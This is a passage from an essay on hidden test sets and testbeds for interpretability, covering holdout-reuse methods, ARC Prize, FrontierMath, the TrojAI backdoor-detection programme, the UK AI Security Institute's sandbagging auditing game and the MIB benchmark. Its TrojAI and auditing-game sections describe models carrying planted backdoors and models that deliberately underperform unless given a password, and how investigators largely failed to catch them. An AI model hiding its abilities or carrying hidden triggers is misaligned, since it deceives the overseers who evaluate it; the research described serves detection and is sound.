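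A researcher who keeps every change that raises the score and drops every change that lowers it is running a mild version of the same procedure, even if they are honest and wouldn't submit coin flips.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder rule, limits what the holder reveals. The holder records each team's best error rate so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step η, the holder publishes the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the holder repeats the old rate. Lists of coin-flip answers reveal very little under this rule, because few of them beat the previous best and each success makes the next one harder.

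The proof counts how much an entrant can learn. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a team can improve by a full step only about 1/η times, however often it submits. That leaves a limited number of possible histories, and the bound for fixed submissions can cover all of them at once. With a suitable step, the gap between the posted best result and the true performance of the best submission is, with high probability, at most of order

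(ln(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3).

Blum and Hardt also prove that no rule can guarantee an error smaller than order √((ln *k*)/*n*). They give a version that sets the step automatically from how much two submissions' errors differ across the test items. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a real contest on predicting photo quality, the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay shows that the rule does no harm, but the evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the coin-flip simulation.

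A team with several accounts can get around a rule applied to each team separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed to keep the error within ε grows linearly with the number of accounts and as 1/ε³. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the rule to each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team, which makes extra accounts pointless.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a different method, an algorithm called Thresholdout. The holder keeps a public set of items with answers and a hidden set, the holdout, and computes each submission's average score on both. If the two scores are close, the holder returns the public score, which the entrant could have computed anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, the entrant has probably overfitted to the public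 items, and the holder returns the hidden score with random noise added and subtracts one from a budget *B*. When the budget runs out, the holder stops answering. The threshold is also slightly random, so that entrants can't find its exact value.

Dwork and colleagues prove that *m* answers will all be within τ of the truth, with probability at least 1 − β and for as long as the budget lasts, if the number of hidden items is at least of order

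(ln(*m*/β) / τ²) · min{ *B*, √( *B* · ln( ln(*m*/β) / τ ) ) }.

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so the holder can answer an enormous number of them. Entrants use up some of the hidden set each time they overfit.

Both results describe how errors grow, but neither guarantees much for a testbed of realistic size. With 720 hidden models, as many as Pando has in total, and 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees the posted score only to within about 37 percentage points, even with the best choice of step. With the constants in its proof, Thresholdout needs about 1.4 million hidden items to guarantee that 100 answers stay within ten points, with a budget of one. These are worst-case guarantees against a determined opponent, and both methods should do far better against ordinary entrants. Still, a holder with a few hundred models would do better to limit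 submissions strictly and keep a second hidden set for the final ranking.

### Ten thousand scores on a hundred puzzles

ARC Prize has documented the risk of heavily reusing a small private test set. In the first two versions of its ARC-AGI benchmark, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) estimates that these competitions disclosed about 10,000 scores, and warns that entrants may have adapted to the quirks of those puzzles. The true number of scores may be higher, since *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports 17,789 entries in 2024 alone, although entries that crashed may not have received a score.

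With 10,000 scores on 100 items, theory gives no protection against a determined attacker. But the coin-flip attack needs yes-or-no answers, and the answers here are grids, which a random guess almost never gets right. In 2024, the organisers introduced a separate semi-private set of 100 tasks, which allows a rough check for inflated scores. The program that won that year's prize scored 53.5% on the old private tasks and 56.0% on the semi-private ones. The 2020 winner scored about 20% and 17%. With 100 tasks, differences of three points could easily be due to chance. The two sets may not be equally hard, so this doesn't rule out some adaptation, but the winning scores don't look badly inflated.

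The organisers still changed the design for ARC-AGI-2, making two hidden sets of 120 tasks. The semi-private set supplied scores during the contest, which drew 15,154 entries, and the private set decided the final result (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Entrants could therefore adapt only to tasks that didn't count towards the final result. The organisers also tested the puzzles on people and balanced the sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. If an AI system scores differently on the two sets, overfitting is therefore a more likely explanation than a difference in difficulty.

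Limiting scores did not address a newer problem, which is training on synthetic imitations of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The organisers believe that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. They cite Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was given grids of plain numbers and referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code even though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The model had clearly learned a good deal about ARC, but it could have done so from public material. The episode doesn't establish that anyone saw the private tasks, or how much the training raised the model's score.

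For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers published 25 interactive games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden, half of them semi-private and half fully private. They deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones. This makes training on similar games less useful, but it is hard to combine with Thresholdout, because even honest entrants will score differently on the two sets and Thresholdout's budget will soon run out.

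### Making new models

Interpretability testbeds have an advantage here because a program can generate their answers. After every round, a holder with Pando's code could generate new decision trees, train new models and retire the old ones. Each new model requires a training run, but the testbed doesn't have to be redesigned.

Fresh models don't help if entrants have learned the patterns shared by all the generator's models. The simple program that beat most of Pando's tools by assuming a tree would also beat them on new trees. An entrant with more resources could train a network on thousands of generated models until it recognised the patterns the generator leaves in their weights. The network would score extremely well on the hidden models, but its score would be very weak evidence of how it would perform on models made another way.

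Researchers in causal discovery, who try to infer from data which variables influence others, also rely on simulated systems with known answers and already have this problem. In many simulations, a variable's variance grows with each step down the causal chain, so a method can recover much of the order just by sorting the variables by variance. Newer methods are neural networks that developers pretrain on large collections of simulated systems, which may resemble those in the test.

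In response, *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a pool of 1,200 simulated systems. A program generated 1,000 of them from a wide range of settings. Another 100 represent practical processes, such as how a household responds to wildfire smoke, and the last 100 contain real scientific equations. The team published half of each group and reserved the other half for a leaderboard. They plan to release the reserved systems in stages as new ones replace them.

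The reserved half protects against memorising, but it comes from the same three construction processes as the public half, so a method that has learned the patterns those processes produce will do well on both. Li and colleagues partly address this by using three processes instead of one. Rankings changed considerably between the three groups and no method won in all of them, which a benchmark built with a single process would have hidden. They also compared each pretrained method's results on the kinds of system its developers had listed as training material with its results on other kinds. The pretrained methods' advantage over a group of older, untrained methods usually shrank on unfamiliar kinds, but only by up to about six percentage points on average. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison depends on developers' own descriptions of their training data.

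For planted models, the equivalent would be to vary the kind of rule, the training recipe and the underlying model, and to keep at least one generator secret. A method that does well only on models from the published generators has probably overfitted to them.

### Trusting the holder

Keeping the answers secret means trusting the test's holder instead of the entrants. The holder can leak answers, favour a sponsor or give some entrants more attempts than others. Two disputes over AI leaderboards show how this can happen without a security breach.

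FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch AI, a research organisation that also runs the tests. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI, whose models are tested on the problems, commissioned 300 of them. OpenAI owns these and can see the problems and the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI held back. OpenAI verbally agreed not to train on the material.

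The 50 withheld questions provide only a weak check. A model that had benefited from the other 250 should do worse on them, but if a model solves about half the questions, chance alone can produce a 15-point gap between the two groups, so a smaller unfair advantage would go unnoticed. Even if OpenAI never trained on the problems, its staff could learn from them which skills to work on. An AI company that paid for an interpretability testbed and also entered its own methods would be in the same position.

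Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers, so it has no answer key to steal. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies could privately test many unreleased variants and choose which results to make public. It counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and the Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Still, this practice inflates scores just as reporting the best of several attempts does, and here the test's holder makes it possible. The luckiest of 27 equally good variants will score, on average, about two standard errors above its true level.

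ARC Prize has written rules against both problems. Sponsors get no access to hidden tasks, and the organisation discloses its donors. Staff and board members with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. When ARC Prize tests an unreleased model, it publishes the results within 30 days of the model's release, and a sponsor can't delay them. Three outside academics review the policy, but not each result. A holder of interpretability testbeds could adopt most of this with little effort, and should also publish how many times each team has submitted.

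### What outsiders can't check

Hidden tests contain mistakes just as public ones do, but fewer people can find them. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026. Only 12 of the 338 problems in the corrected set are public, so outsiders can't challenge the rest as they challenged AxBench's labels.

Outsiders may be unable to verify even a basic property of a hidden test set, such as its difficulty. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, for both people and AI systems. But in its current testing policy, ARC Prize expects scores on the semi-private set to be higher than on the public games. The organisers may have learned more since the earlier description, but nobody outside can inspect the games to check.

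Secrecy also can't improve a badly chosen answer key. An analysis of the 2020 ARC contest found that 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one entry, mostly through brute-force search rather than the reasoning the puzzles were meant to measure. About half the tasks were therefore poor tests, even though they were well hidden. The risk is greater for interpretability because even a testbed's builders can be unsure of its ground truth, as InterpBench's were. If a hidden key lists one circuit and the network also uses a second, a method that finds both will lose marks, and its inventors will have no way to show that the key is wrong.

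Li and colleagues argue that a permanently hidden test is hard to inspect or reproduce, so they release their reserved systems in stages. The same schedule would suit planted models. After each round, the holder could publish the retired models with their answers, training code and every submitted result, so that entrants could contest the answers before the holder reused the recipe in the next round.

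## Government bodies as builders and holders

Training new models for every round of testing and running outsiders' code on them costs more than most research groups can afford. The US government paid for both in TrojAI, a programme on backdoors in AI models, which are planted behaviours that stay dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. TrojAI opened its first round in June 2020 and was still adding rounds in December 2024. It had different organisations build the testbed and run the methods on it, whereas RAVEL, AxBench, InterpBench and Pando each came from a single team that did both.

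The money came from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led the testing with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. These testers built the models and held the answers. Four contracted teams from companies and universities wrote the detectors.

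The programme's funder, testers and contracted teams jointly wrote its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which makes its general praise for the programme less credible. The technical chapters are more useful, partly because several of their results are unflattering.

### How a round worked

For each round, the testers chose a kind of model, trained many copies and planted a backdoor in about half of them. They discarded models that did badly on ordinary inputs or whose backdoor failed too often, and split the rest into training, test and holdout sets. In the image round of February 2021, the contracted teams and the public received 1,007 training models. NIST kept 288 test models for scoring and 288 holdout models to check whether entrants had overfitted to the test.

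Entrants packed their detector into a container, a single file with a program and all the software it needs, and uploaded it. A script at NIST looked for new uploads about every ten minutes, copied each one to an isolated virtual machine, disconnected the network and ran the program on the hidden models. For each model, the detector output the probability that the model contained a backdoor. The score then went on a public leaderboard. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours, and could first check for crashes on a separate server with a few public models.

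The testers had considered sending out the hidden models instead, but they wanted automatic detectors rather than people solving the problem by hand. Running sealed programs took extra engineering effort because research code often needs its author's help to keep working.

The first scoring rule caused trouble. If a detector gives a model probability *p* of having a backdoor, its cross-entropy penalty is

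−ln(*p*) if the model has one, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't.

The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half of that, 0.345. A detector that is right about nine models in ten and always states 99% confidence has an average penalty of (9 × 0.01 + 4.61) / 10 ≈ 0.47, which misses the target. Capping its stated confidence at 90% lowers the average to (9 × 0.105 + 2.30) / 10 ≈ 0.33, so the detector passes with the same answers.

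The contracted teams soon learned to do this, and Reese and colleagues report that the teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities. The programme later switched to the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Stretching or shrinking the probabilities doesn't change the AUC as long as their order stays the same. The testers had no detector of their own to promote, but their first metric still diverted entrants from finding backdoors.

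### What the models cost

The testers made 19,264 models for the rounds over the whole programme. Reese and colleagues count 24 detection rounds. In a few late rounds, entrants had to remove a backdoor instead of finding one, and the table includes those models too.

| Kind of model | First round | Models | Storage (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 6,790 | 1,042 |
| Smaller language models, each trained for one task | March 2021 | 6,882 | 1,088 |
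| Object detectors | Mid-2022 | 918 | 208 |
| Cybersecurity models | December 2022 | 2,568 | 44 |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | July 2023 | 1,912 | 61 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 194 | 815 |
| All | | 19,264 | 3,259 |

The testers also kept 28,235 leftover models that were surplus or had failed the accuracy checks, so they trained about two and a half models for each one they used. A simple image model took five to ten hours to train on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip. At that rate, the 1,583 models of the February 2021 round alone would take between 8,000 and 16,000 A100 hours.

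Scoring needed much less hardware. One machine ran everybody's submissions, first with six graphics chips and later with four newer ones. A university department could probably afford such a machine, though not the staff to keep it secure and answer entrants' questions for years. This suggests that public money matters most for building the models, and that a smaller institution could hold the testbed if somebody else paid for the models.

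### Whether the detectors had overfitted

The testers ran the detectors from the February 2021 round on all three groups of models to see whether repeated scoring had leaked hidden answers. Among the submissions they plotted, no detector did noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout models.

Testing on hidden models did reveal overfitting to the public training models. One team, made up of the contractor Perspecta and Purdue and Rutgers universities, made three early submissions that did very well on the training models and badly on both hidden groups. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it met the target. If the team had only had the public models to go by, it would have had little reason to give up the earlier versions. This is direct evidence of the value of hidden models, though it comes from one team in one round.

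Detectors were also specialised to their own round. The testers ran the detectors from each of three successive image rounds on the models from the other two. In the middle round, a team from the chip designer ARM and the University of California San Diego did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. The Perspecta team's detectors improved in this respect, and by the third of these rounds some of them did well on two rounds and reasonably on the other. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, but also list overfitting to particular rounds as a constant problem.

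The holdout models could not have revealed this specialisation, because they were made by the same process as the test models. The clearest example comes from the first large-language-model round, in which the testers admitted a backdoored model only if every backdoor in it worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on the 12 test models, so the test could not rank them. The Software Engineering Institute later ran the same four detectors on 12 rejected models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing.

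With so few models, the exact drop is uncertain, and a similar experiment in an earlier round on question answering lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. But the admission rule was sensible quality control, made by people with no favourite method, and it still hid a serious weakness in a leading detector. A holder could guard against this with little extra work by keeping the rejected models and scoring the winning detectors on them.

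### Neutral builders still have to choose

The testers' choices also affected which kinds of detector did well. The contracted teams mostly settled on either analyzing the weights for statistical oddities or searching for an input that triggers the backdoor. Weight analysis works best when the test models are fine-tuned copies of one public model, while trigger search works better on models trained from scratch, so any builder's choice of training method helps one approach or the other. The testers preferred training from scratch because it produced more varied models, but for large language models they could only afford fine-tuning.

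Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they controlled for the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, far more than anyone could test. They could analyse around 300. Many detectors coped with changes of architecture but were very sensitive to details such as how fast and how long the testers had trained a model.

TrojAI's answer key was also incomplete. The testers knew which models had planted backdoors, but sometimes an ordinary model learns a misleading shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, that behaves much like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans", and they caused false alarms throughout the programme. A detector that flags such a model loses marks even though it has found something real. "Clean" in the answer key therefore means only that nobody planted a backdoor, and an interpretability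 testbed built on trained models would have the same gap in its ground truth.

### What TrojAI found about interpretability

A program could win on the TrojAI leaderboard by recognising statistical traces left when the backdoor was planted, without identifying what the backdoor did or where in the network it was. TrojAI therefore tested methods that examine a model for hidden behaviour, which is only part of what an interpretability testbed could measure.

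The Software Engineering Institute tried some interpretability methods on TrojAI's models separately. It first trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers of two question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored. If a feature stood for the backdoor, the trigger should change the set of active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. The researchers measured the overlap between the set *A* of features active without the trigger and the set *B* active with it:

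overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The overlap was lower in the backdoored model at several layers. But the researchers had also tried a harmless word about as common as the trigger, and the overlap between harmless inputs was lower too, so they concluded they had no evidence of a backdoor feature. Without the harmless word, they could easily have reported a success. The experiment covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't establish that sparse autoencoders can't find backdoors.

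Linear probes did much better. The researchers took 40 of the 209 language models trained for the April 2024 round and gave a probe examples with the backdoor active and inactive. Across backdoors, the best probe's AUC averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. For most backdoors, the signal reached its maximum strength by the fourth or fifth of the model's 32 layers.

These scores are impressive, but the probe learned from labelled examples of the backdoor it was looking for, and an auditor with such examples would already know about the backdoor. The scores also fell into two groups, with averages of 0.998 and 0.865, depending on how regularly the hidden response had followed the trigger during training. This choice by the builders predicted a probe's success far better than batch size or the number of passes through the data. As with the model organisms that Szablewski and colleagues trained,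 the way a model is built can affect the results as much as the method being tested.

The Software Engineering Institute developed a method for making recovered image triggers recognisable to people and entered it in a competition run by others. An organisation that also runs tests should submit its own methods to outside tests in this way.

### Late to language models, and short of outsiders

TrojAI's first large-language-model round came in April 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had 24 models, half of them for training. The largest models in the programme had 9 billion weights, and the programme never included reasoning models or AI agents. Large language models made up 1% of the programme's models and a quarter of its storage.

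Slow government procedure explains only part of the delay. The testers needed models whose weights they could change, and one of the first suitable ones, Meta's LLaMA, was released in February 2023. A round opened 14 months later. Reese and colleagues also say that producing varied, high-quality test models became harder as the models grew. A company with its own large models and training clusters could have started earlier, though it would have had an interest in the results.

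The programme published its datasets and opened its leaderboard to attract outside researchers, but Reese and colleagues admit that they "had hoped to engage with the research community more than was achieved". The entry requirements may have put people off. An outside team had to register an institutional contact, package its code to run unattended and wait for feedback through a slow upload cycle, without the contracts that paid the main teams. The public models reached a wider audience, and researchers elsewhere used them to develop new methods. A state programme that wants outsiders to compete would probably have to pay some of them, or at least employ engineers to help them package their code.

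Having several separate teams did help in a way that a single group could not have. The testers got better results by combining detectors from different teams than by combining detectors from one team, evidently because the teams had made different mistakes. However, the gains from combining did not always carry over to the holdout models.

### The UK institute's auditing game

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has used planted behaviours in a different way. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest between two teams. Sandbagging is when a model hides its abilities during a test. Ten of the paper's 13 authors work at the institute, two at the non-profit FAR.AI and one at Anthropic.

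A building team of three or four people made five models. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning they did worse on some tests unless the input contained a kind of password, which let the builders prove that the ability was still there. The other three were honest, but the builders gave two of them odd habits meant to cause false alarms. An investigating team of the same size then had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the builders had trained them. A referee enforced the rules and judged the evidence.

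To win outright, the investigators had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was, with evidence the referee could follow. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes on the activations. After 160 person-hours they had classified one model in five correctly. They were 91% to 95% confident that the three honest models were sandbagging, and the only model they declared fit to deploy was a sandbagger.

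The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, without learning how they had scored so far. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one honest model, but lowered their overall suspicion of the other sandbagger. They ended with two correct out of five, when random guessing would have yielded two or three.

In the game, probes for deception correctly pointed to a sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms, as the builders had intended. The investigators found the probes hard to validate and gave them little weight. Taylor and colleagues think that relying on the probes more would have led to somewhat better predictions. A leaderboard that scores only a program's output would not have revealed this problem, because even a tool with a good signal adds nothing to an audit if the investigators don't trust it.

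After the game, once they knew the answers, both teams tried sparse autoencoders and several other methods, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that the investigators could have won with them, because they would not have had time during the game to try so many methods and settings. Most published tests of interpretability methods are run under these easier conditions, by people who already know the answers.

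Because the builders wanted to fool the investigators, they had no reason to make any method look good. But a builder who wants to win may produce models that are harder to catch than any that would arise by accident. The rules limited this risk by forbidding the builders to train directly against probes. The separation between the two teams depended on people within one small collaboration keeping secrets from one another. The teams ran a trial game partly to find gaps in this separation, and investigators had to disclose anything they had accidentally learned.

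The format takes a lot of human time. The 240 hours come to 48 per model. At that rate, examining a hundred models, enough to measure a success rate to within about ten percentage points, would take one person 4,800 hours, or more than two and a half years. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those in the trial, and one investigating team are too few to estimate detection rates. But both sandbaggers were versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, almost eight times the size of TrojAI's largest model. The two designs could be combined, with automatic scoring on many small models and occasional games on large ones.

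Besides running its own game, the institute helped to fund Pando, as did NIST.

### What followed the US AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for a programme to advance interpretability, the control of AI systems and their robustness to attack. The programme would be led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), together with the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the plan, as quoted by Breaking Defense, experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

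AI Forge pays for university research. Its organisers held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for applicants, followed in June. It promises university researchers access to computing and models on the scale of the leading companies. If the companies provide this access, and if it includes the models' weights, academics could test methods on models that have so far been closed to them.

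The guide also requires "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks" for interpretability methods, but none of its five interpretability challenges calls for building models with known answers. One challenge is to trace failures without access to a model's internals, and another is to judge scientific work done by AI systems, so only part of the programme concerns interpretability in the sense of techniques that use weights or activations. A research team could meet the benchmark requirement with a testbed, but it could also use a test of its own design, in which case the government would be funding researchers to assess their own methods.

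Progress has been slow for the field. The guide and a request for information came out more than ten months after the plan. According to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, each university had to send a single response, authorised by its vice president for research, its provost or an equivalent official. A call for short proposals and a first "Pitch Day" were to follow. In November 2026 the programme's portal, run by GovSignals, showed a second set of challenges, with two on interpretability, down from five. It described how to apply but listed no awards.

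NIST's centre has meanwhile concentrated on what AI models can do, which it can study without knowing how they do it. AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of models, some of them unreleased, for capabilities and risks that matter to national security. In November the centre published a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI systems add to what people can do.

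This looks like a missed opportunity, because the centre's parent organisation ran TrojAI's tests. The software that received, isolated and scored the containers is public. AI Forge could pay one group to build models with planted behaviours and have NIST hold the answers, while its university teams compete. That would probably cost much less than starting a new programme.

### Whether a state should hold the answers

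The most common argument for giving governments this job is that they can get access to models that others can't. The companies that signed agreements with the US centre let it examine models that no academic can see. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, to request access for an evaluation. But permission to evaluate a model is not enough to build a testbed from it. Most interpretability methods need the weights, and planting a behaviour requires training the model, which a company may refuse even if it accepts government testing. The UK institute worked with an Anthropic researcher and still built its game from models that anyone can download, so for now the access argument rests mostly on what governments could do.

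The argument that government bodies can fund testbeds is better supported. TrojAI paid for thousands of models and several competing teams over more than four years, longer than many research grants last. It also funded work that brings academics little credit, such as keeping a server secure and rerunning old detectors. However, the funding lasted only as long as the programme. Reese and colleagues remark that TrojAI seems to be ending too soon, just as language models make its subject more pressing. They expect other programmes at IARPA and DARPA to continue the work. A testbed that needs new models after every round would be safer with a permanent budget than with a series of projects.

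Governments can also be neutral between methods, and TrojAI's testers appear to have been. They had no detector on the leaderboard, and they published evidence that some of the leading ones failed. But a state's own concerns affect what it tests. The intelligence agencies worried about buying a model from an untrustworthy supplier, so TrojAI focused on detecting tampering. Researchers who want to know whether a model has developed deceptive aims by itself would have planted different behaviours and asked for different answers. AI Forge's insistence on "mission-relevant" tests will probably influence its benchmarks in a similar way.

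Political control is a more immediate concern for the US centre. It began as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed in 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, after a presidential order to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA rushing to obey the same order while some employees raised concerns. Although a new name does little harm to a hidden test set, losing the people who look after it could damage it. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relays a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

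None of this means anybody has interfered with a test result, and TrojAI's rounds continued through a change of president. TrojAI had contracts, a fixed plan and a low public profile, whereas the centre deals directly with the largest AI companies on a subject the president speaks about. Running a testbed for interpretability methods would attract less political attention than deciding whether a company may release a model, so it would be better to keep the two jobs in separate offices.

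Government pay makes it hard to hire people who could build good testbeds, since AI companies want the same researchers and can pay them far more. TrojAI avoided this problem by having university-run laboratories do much of the testing, which also gave the programme some institutional memory outside the civil service. But each new task needs a contract, and negotiating contracts is one reason government programmes are slow.

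Secrecy could do the most lasting damage. The US centre's agreements allow it to test models in classified settings, which may be reasonable for work on weapons. An interpretability testbed run that way would have all the weaknesses of a hidden test set, and outsiders could never correct it. They might not learn which methods had failed. An intelligence agency paid for TrojAI, but the programme still published its training models, its leaderboard and eventually an account of its own mistakes. A government that funds a new testbed could write the same duties into the contract, including a date for releasing the hidden models.

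## Academic consortia and shared tasks

University researchers can start a testbed without waiting for a state to fund it. *MIB* introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in April 2025. The paper has 23 authors, one unaffiliated and the rest from nine universities and two research organisations. Within seven months the benchmark had served as the test in a shared task, a competition whose organisers score every entrant on the same items.

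A group this large should be less likely than a single team to build a test around one method. But the field is so small that some of the same people built the benchmark, organised the competition and entered it.

### Finding a circuit

MIB uses four public language models, ranging from about 0.1 to 8 billion weights. The models work out who receives something in a short sentence (in "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave an apple to", the missing last word is "Mary"), do two-digit arithmetic, and answer multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and about school science.

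In the first track, entrants look for the circuit behind one of these tasks. They upload either an importance score for every connection in the network or nine circuits of set sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the connections. The scorer leaves the circuit unchanged and gives every other connection the value it would have had on an altered prompt, such as one that lists the answers in a different order. If the circuit does the task, the model should still give its original answer.

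Let *m* be the model's preference for the original answer over the altered prompt's answer, measured on its raw output scores. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* is

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *N* is the full network and ∅ is the network with every connection altered. Suppose the full network prefers the original answer by 4 points and the altered one has a preference of −4. A circuit with a preference of 2 then has a faithfulness of 6/8 = 0.75. If a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, its preference might rise to 6, which gives a faithfulness of 1.25.

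Researchers disagree about whether that second circuit is better, so MIB reports two scores. Both follow faithfulness as the circuit grows to include a larger fraction *k* of the connections:

CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*,  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It rewards finding components that help with the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. It rewards circuits that behave like the model, including where the model does badly.

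The scorer estimates these areas from results at ten circuit sizes, joined by straight lines. Most of the sizes are close to zero, so the circuit with half of the connections gets 40% of the weight, while all the circuits with 1% or less of the connections share about 1.4%. This weighting is odd for interpretability, because researchers usually want a circuit small enough to study. A method could become much better at finding small circuits without its score changing noticeably.

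### Finding a variable

The second track is about finding where a model holds a single intermediate quantity, such as the 1 that is carried when adding 17 and 25. The entrant uploads a function that turns the model's activations into features, its inverse, and a list of the features that supposedly hold the carried digit. The scorer then takes those features' values from "30 + 47", where there is nothing to carry, and inserts them while the model works on "17 + 25". If the entrant has found the right features, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

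No method did well at finding the carried digit, and results on Gemma 2 were at chance. *MIB* concedes that the models may have no variable for the carried digit, so a low score could mean either that a method failed or that there was nothing to find. Most of MIB has this problem because it tests methods on ordinary models whose workings researchers have only guessed at.

One small extra model does have ground truth because the team trained it, in the style of InterpBench, to complete the Mary-and-John sentences using a planted circuit. The team scores methods on this model by AUC, as in TrojAI, to measure how well they distinguish connections inside the circuit from those outside it.

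| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2, same task (lower is better) | CMD on Qwen 2.5, same task (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate, averaged over activations (EAP-IG-activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Gradient estimate, averaged over inputs (EAP-IG-inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Simple gradient estimate, with mean values as replacements | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
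| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Altering each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The first three methods use gradients to estimate the effect of changing one connection. The information flow routes method keeps a connection if the vectors at its two ends are similar. Altering the connections one by one gave the best CMD on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the planted circuit, possibly because this method is so slow that the team could run it on only a few examples.

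EAP-IG-inputs scored best overall on faithfulness but only tied with information flow routes at finding the planted circuit. One planted model is too few to rank the methods. Still, the two kinds of score differ enough that high faithfulness is weak evidence that a method would find a known circuit.

### Fifty questions

MIB has public data for training, tuning and testing, and a private test set reserved for the leaderboard. The private Mary-and-John sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public ones, so a circuit that works only for names in the public data should score lower on them.

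The private sets vary greatly in size. The science questions number 1,188 in the easy set and 586 in the hard one, but there are only 50 multiple-choice questions about colours. If a method's swaps work on about 75% of questions, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 12 points either way. Averaging over layers and kinds of altered prompt, as MIB does, helps less than it might seem to, because the same 50 questions are behind every average. Comparing two methods question by question would cancel some of the noise. About 470 questions would bring the standard error down to two points, and the questions follow a simple template, so writing more would be cheap.

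### The 2025 competition

The 2025 shared task was a competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models that has run every year since 2018. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports four teams and ten methods. TrojAI also had four main teams, but it paid them.

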